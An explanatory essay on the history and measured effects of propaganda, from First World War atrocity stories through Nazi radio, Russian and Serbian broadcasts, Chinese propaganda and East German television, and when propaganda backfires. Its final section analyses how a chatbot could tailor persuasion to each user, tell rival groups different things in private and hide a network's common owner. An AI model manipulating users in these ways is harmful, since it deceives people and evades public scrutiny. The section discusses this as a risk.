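During the First World War, British newspapers printed false stories about German soldiers cutting off Belgian children's hands and a German factory boiling dead soldiers for fat. But the German army had killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, as historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later established. In 1915 an official British committee under Lord Bryce published a report that mixed real killings with lurid inventions. It relied on about 1,200 statements, mostly from unnamed, unsworn witnesses.

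The corpse factory story was discredited in 1925, after American newspapers reported that John Charteris, a former head of British army intelligence in France, had boasted of inventing it. He denied this, but the foreign secretary accepted in Parliament that the story had never had any basis. Two books made such exposures widely known. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell described in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) how governments on both sides had built up hatred of the enemy. Arthur Ponsonby, a British politician who had opposed the war, collected wartime lies in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928). The historian Adrian Gregory has since argued that some of Ponsonby's own examples were false, including one that a German newspaper had made up.

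In 1937 a group of American academics founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which taught students and adults to recognise seven propaganda devices, such as name-calling and the appeal to join the bandwagon. Its lessons were similar to prebunking, and critics objected that they made people suspicious of everything, as critics of the Bad News game do now. The institute stopped work soon after the United States entered the Second World War.

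Historians disagree about whether this distrust made people slower to believe true reports of Nazi crimes. Deborah Lipstadt showed in *Beyond Belief* (1986) that American newspapers often treated news of the mass murder of Jews with suspicion or put it on inside pages, and she gives the memory of false atrocity stories as one reason. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse factory story. The British and American governments then removed a mention of gas chambers from a joint declaration on German crimes in Poland.

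Other historians put more weight on different causes. Walter Laqueur argued in *The Terrible Secret* (1980) that many people had the information but could not take it in. When the Polish courier Jan Karski told US Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter about the killings, Frankfurter replied that he did not think Karski was lying but was unable to believe him. Tony Kushner has emphasised that liberal assumptions in Britain and the United States made it hard to acknowledge that the Nazis were singling out Jews. Officials also held some stories back, so the public had no chance to discount them. In July 1941 Britain's Ministry of Information advised its staff to use horror sparingly, write about indisputably innocent people, and leave out political opponents and Jews.

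Opinion polls suggest that disbelief was common but not universal. When Gallup asked Americans in January 1943 about reports that the Germans had killed two million Jews, 47% thought the reports were true, 29% thought they were rumour, and the rest had no opinion. By November 1944, 76% believed that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps, though many guessed far too low a number. The polls didn't record why people doubted the reports, so they can't separate the effect of earlier propaganda from ordinary incredulity. Disbelief doesn't explain much of the failure to help. In November 1938, 94% of Americans disapproved of the Nazis' treatment of Jews, yet more than 70% opposed letting in more Jewish refugees.

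The interwar years are still the clearest example of a public learning to distrust mass persuasion. That distrust took most of a decade to spread, and it reduced trust in honest reports too, as we would expect if listeners rationally discounted what they heard. Distrust also changed propaganda more than it stopped it. *Selling War* (Nicholas Cull, 1995) describes how British officials at first avoided open campaigning in the United States because they knew Americans resented the propaganda of the previous war. They instead helped American journalists report from London, and later ran covert operations from an office in New York.

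### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

The interwar evidence comes from letters, memos and a few polls. Economists and political scientists have measured other campaigns by comparing places that could receive a broadcast with similar places that couldn't. In Germany, a town's radio reception depended on the terrain and the position of transmitters. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used these differences to study two changes in what the stations broadcast. In 1929 the democratic government added political news slanted in its favour and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations switched to Nazi propaganda.

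Both the Weimar government and the Nazis gained votes from radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that without it, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. By the March 1933 election, the Nazis had controlled the stations for only five weeks. The government's broadcasts had a persuasion rate of about 37% in 1930, compared with about 10% for the Nazis' in 1933. The government had the easier task, because a listener could follow its advice by voting for any moderate party or by staying at home. Both rates assume that four voters listened to each registered radio.

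Elections were no longer a guide to opinion in the later 1930s, so Adena and colleagues counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, mostly after Germans had denounced them, and the antisemitic letters that residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger raised deportations by 21% and letters by 22%.

The average effects combine opposite reactions in different cities. Adena and colleagues looked separately at cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century. In cities where townspeople attacked Jews in 1349, during the Black Death, radio had about three times the average effect. In cities where they did not, a stronger radio signal reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

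This reversal depends a good deal on how the researchers identified tolerant places. When they instead used the 1924 vote for a far-right alliance, radio typically had no effect in the quarter of places with the lowest vote, which indicates resistance but not a reversal. They had not expected a reversal there, because people could be antisemitic without voting for that alliance. The letters are also a weak measure, since the average city sent fewer than two.

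Even if the broadcasts really did reduce denunciations, that would not show that they made anyone think better of Jews. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false learned from it how dangerous the regime was, and that some became more willing to resist or to hide people. Those listeners would have changed their opinion of the regime, but not necessarily of Jews.

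### Broadcasts from a hostile neighbour

In 2014, Russian television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but missed their neighbours because of the terrain. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared how these places voted in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea. Voters who had supported pro-Russian candidates were more likely to support them again if they could receive Russian television. Voters who already disliked Russia either didn't respond or turned further against it. Because the area had historically leaned towards Russia, the broadcasts increased the pro-Russian vote overall, while also driving the two groups apart.

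In the AI experiments, by contrast, the people who initially disagreed moved furthest towards the AI's position. The difference may be partly due to who was listening. Researchers paid participants to read the AI's arguments, whereas Ukrainians who disliked Russia could change the channel, so some of those who "didn't respond" may never have watched. A chatbot also answers each person's objections. Russian television could not do this, and it was defending a country that had just seized part of Ukraine.

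Propaganda can backfire when people overhear messages meant for someone else, as it did in Croatian villages near the Serbian border. Serbia and Croatia fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and Serbian public radio continued to promote Serbian nationalism afterwards. For *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues tested reception in 139 of these villages with an ordinary radio and could pick up Serbian public stations in 16 of them. In those 16 villages, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won about 2.6 percentage points more of the vote in 2007, compared with an average of 7%. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also about twice as common.

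In a small street survey, about three-quarters of people in Croatian villages that received Serbian radio said they sometimes listened to it. Those who did were fonder of Serbian music, so they were probably not tuning in to be insulted. The researchers also played short recordings to Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that Serbs had occupied during the war. Students who heard news and songs from Serbian public radio became more hostile to Serbs than students who heard a Croatian station. An independent Serbian station had a smaller effect. None of the news items mentioned the war, though one of the songs from public radio honoured a Serbian commander accused of war crimes.

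Only 16 villages were in the exposed group, so the result could partly reflect chance differences between villages. But the estimate hardly changed when DellaVigna and colleagues accounted for each village's population and war history, and Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect. Among exposed Croats who would not otherwise have voted for an extreme nationalist party, only 3% to 4% did so because of Serbian radio.

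This was backlash in the broad sense, but not a failed attempt at persuasion. The stations were trying to strengthen national feeling among Serbs, and nothing suggests that they cared what Croats thought. The Republicans who became more conservative in Christopher Bail's Twitter experiment may have reacted similarly.

### Propaganda that people dislike and obey

Propaganda can fail to persuade people and still get a government what it wants. Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, tested this in China in April 2016 with 598 people from an online work platform. Three groups each read a different piece of real, crude propaganda, and a control group read none. The first group read a gushing poem about the country's leader, Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a state broadcaster's pledge of absolute loyalty. The second read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who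 had criticised the government. The third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with that year's New Year television gala, which many Chinese viewers had mocked online.

| Compared with the control group, in points out of 100 | Poem | Editorial | Gala report | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with China's overall situation | −8.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Interest in moving abroad | +6.1 | +6.8 | +1.4 | +4.7 |
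| Willingness to protest | −6.7 | −8.4 | −5.9 | −6.9 |

In a study by Huang, a propaganda poem made people think worse of their country and made them less willing to protest. Huang's explanation is that anyone can see the poem is absurd, so a government that can put it in front of the whole nation must be powerful. Similarly, an earlier study by Huang found that Chinese students with more political education at university were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they thought the state was stronger and were less willing to dissent.

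The experiment measured what people said within minutes of reading, and admitting to a wish to protest is risky in China even in an anonymous survey. Some participants may have become more careful about their answers rather than less willing to protest. The difference may not matter much to a government that wants to prevent protests. Huang expects the damage to the government's reputation to matter later, if its power weakens.

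Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, ran a similar test as the Chinese government reversed its position on COVID-19 lockdowns. In November 2022, state media were still defending strict lockdowns. By early December, after protests, the government had dropped nearly all restrictions and state media were praising the reopening. That month, Yang and Zhu showed excerpts from the state news agency to 3,314 people. Some excerpts were soft propaganda, which gives reasons and cites experts, and others were hard propaganda, which uses slogans and commands. Some participants read only the new line, while others read the old line first.

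No version improved people's opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic, and the two soft versions together lowered it by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The two hard versions together lowered willingness to join a protest against a local lockdown by 0.23 points, but the hard reopening message alone had no reliable effect on willingness to protest. That message did make people more likely to think such protests were legitimate, since the central government now seemed to be on the protesters' side.

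People who read only the reopening message, whether soft or hard, became more favourable to the government's policy of reopening, but they thought no better of the government. Yang and Zhu suspect that some of them had wanted to reopen all along and now felt safe saying so.

Soft propaganda can also work without arguments. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) reports experiments with more than 6,800 people in China. Nationalist scenes from television dramas and social media increased anger and hostility to foreign countries, and part of this effect lasted up to a week. The scenes did not improve opinions of the government or reduce willingness to protest.

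Radio may help a dictatorship even if it persuades hardly anyone. Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* summarizes a recent working paper by Sultan Mehmood and colleagues. They found that between 1920 and 1940, Soviet counties with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had roughly 40% more political arrests, and the share of those arrested who were executed was 20% higher. Public resentment would have been a weak limit on a system like this.

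### Lies that viewers could check

East Germany's government could not hide the news from most of its citizens, because they watched West German television. The West German signal reached everywhere except the far north-east and south-east, areas nicknamed the Valley of the Clueless. According to Loughborough University's *TV in the GDR*, fear of a public backlash kept the authorities from jamming the signal.

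In 1989, thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West, and state television news censored and falsified the story. Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula combined 17,551 ratings of state media from East Germany's weekly audience surveys with daily records of West German news coverage. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019), their summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, reports that people strongly disapproved of the censored news if they could see the West German version. The comparison uses differences in reception between places and day-to-day changes in West German coverage.

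The ratings may be unreliable, since bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, calls the methods of East German audience research questionable and manipulative. If the surveys overstated approval of state television equally everywhere, the bias would cancel out in comparisons between districts, but not if people in some districts were more afraid to answer honestly.

West German television had not turned East Germans against their regime in calmer years. A 2009 study by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could receive it in the late 1980s were more satisfied with their political system than those who couldn't. Kern and Hainmueller think Western entertainment made life under communism easier to bear. Outside news may provoke backlash only when viewers catch their government lying about something they urgently care about.

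More often, people who can check a claim just ignore it. Chapman and Gerber (2019), in *Russian propaganda isn't as effective as you may think*, analysed a 2015 survey of 2,200 people in Kyrgyzstan, where about 60% of people watched Russian television daily for political news. Frequent viewers had a worse opinion of the United States and were more likely to blame the West for the war in Ukraine. But they thought no better of Russia's social protections for its residents, which many Kyrgyz families knew about because a relative had worked there. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the West may have chosen to watch more Russian television. That choice is a weaker explanation for the difference between topics, since people fond of Russia should have praised its welfare system too.

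Viewers can also stop watching. Polls reported by Re: Russia found that the share of Russians who never watch television and have no set at home rose from 18% early in the war in Ukraine to 33% in March 2026. Some may be tired of war propaganda, but people in many countries have been giving up television for the internet, so the war probably explains only part of the rise.

### When propaganda backfires

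| Campaign | What the sender gained | Where it backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi radio | Votes, denunciations and antisemitic letters | Cities with no pogrom in 1349 |
| Russian television in Ukraine | A larger pro-Russian vote | Some voters who already disliked Russia |
| Serbian radio in Croatia | Unknown, since its audience was in Serbia | Croatian villages that could receive it |
| Crude propaganda in China | Less willingness to protest | Opinion of the country and its government |
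| COVID-19 messages in China | More support for reopening | Ratings of the government, after contradictory soft messages |
| East German news in 1989 | No measured gain | Viewers with West German television |

All six campaigns had at least one of three features: a hostile audience, claims that people could check, or a crude message. Many campaigns that didn't backfire had at least one too, so these features are not enough to predict backlash. One of the three can also explain almost any failure afterwards.

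Hostility alone is a poor predictor of backlash. Most large modern experiments, with and without AI, have found that opponents of a policy move towards the message, if they move at all. Backlash can also occur without hostility. When Huang divided participants by education, interest in politics, national pride and belief in strong government, some of the propaganda worsened attitudes in every group, including those most inclined to support the state.

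A claim that people can check usually seems to lose its effect rather than backfire, as in Kyrgyzstan. Of Huang's three messages, the report on the New Year gala made the most doubtful factual claim, about a programme that hundreds of millions of people had watched, but it did the least damage. Its language was also the blandest, which hints that tone mattered more than falsehood, though three messages are too few to show this. Huang thinks people who had already seen the propaganda may have reacted less to seeing it again.

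Crude propaganda can still persuade people. Nazi radio was crude, and it worked on average. In Yang and Zhu's experiment, slogans increased support for reopening about as much as reasoned arguments did. Only the reasoned arguments damaged the government's reputation, because they contradicted each other.

In the clearest cases, people learned something bad about the sender from the message. East Germans caught the news lying about people they knew were leaving. Chinese readers saw a leader encouraging his own cult, and Croatian listeners heard that their neighbours still honoured a man accused of war crimes. This fits the earlier model of a distrustful listener, in which a suspect source loses influence but doesn't push belief the other way. A message can still lower people's opinion of its sender. When a government praises itself, its reputation is the topic, so losing people's trust is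 the same as reversing their opinion. A campaign for a housing plan could lose people's trust without making anyone like the plan less.

Reversal may also be rarer than these examples suggest, because researchers chose to look for it in these cases. Adena and colleagues, who reported that propaganda had repelled some Germans, noted that earlier studies of media persuasion had not found such an effect.

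Propaganda that backfired often still benefited the sender overall, though this could depend on the mix of sympathisers and opponents in the audience. Suppose a broadcast moves sympathisers 5 points towards its position and opponents 3 points away. If 60% of a region's people are sympathisers and the rest are opponents, average opinion moves 1.8 points in the sender's favour (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3). If only 30% are sympathisers, it moves 0.6 points against the sender. In both cases, the two groups end up 8 points further apart.

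### How a chatbot differs from a broadcast

A radio station had to send the same programme to both kinds of region and both kinds of listener, but a chatbot can find out in a message or two which kind of listener it is talking to. In the example above, a chatbot that argued only with sympathisers and gave opponents neutral answers would gain 1.5 points even where opponents were in the majority. If the AI experiments are a good guide, it could gain more by arguing with opponents too.

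Adapting to each listener would remove several of the conditions under which broadcasts backfired. A chatbot doesn't need slogans, and it can ask whether a user has relatives working in Russia before praising Russian pensions. It can also tell Serbs and Croats different things in private, so neither group hears what the other is told unless someone publishes the conversation.

Door-to-door persuasion is a closer precedent for AI persuasion than radio is. The sociologist Alex Inkeles estimated in 1950 that the Soviet Communist Party had about two million local agitators, who explained policy to their workmates and neighbours and answered questions. Everyone knew whom the agitators worked for, but people who disagreed had good reason to keep quiet. The owner of a network of chatbots could run them under different names without revealing that they were connected, so users may not know whom to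 blame.

Other differences make a chatbot weaker than a dictatorship's propaganda. Crude propaganda intimidates people partly because they can see that everyone else is getting it too. A private conversation doesn't have that effect, though a government chatbot might frighten people who think it reports their opinions. The Nazis also arrested their rivals and closed independent newspapers, whereas a campaign's chatbot in a democracy has to compete with the other side's. A chatbot's user can also ask it for evidence, which a radio listener in 1933 could not do, or paste its claims into another company's chatbot. This makes checking easier than it was for audiences of earlier propaganda, except East Germans who could receive Western broadcasts.

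However, checking one conversation does not expose a whole campaign. Public distrust between the wars grew out of lies that millions had read in the same newspapers, and Ponsonby could collect those lies because the newspapers still existed. To write a similar book about a network of chatbots, someone would need the operator's records or thousands of users willing to share what the chatbots had told them.
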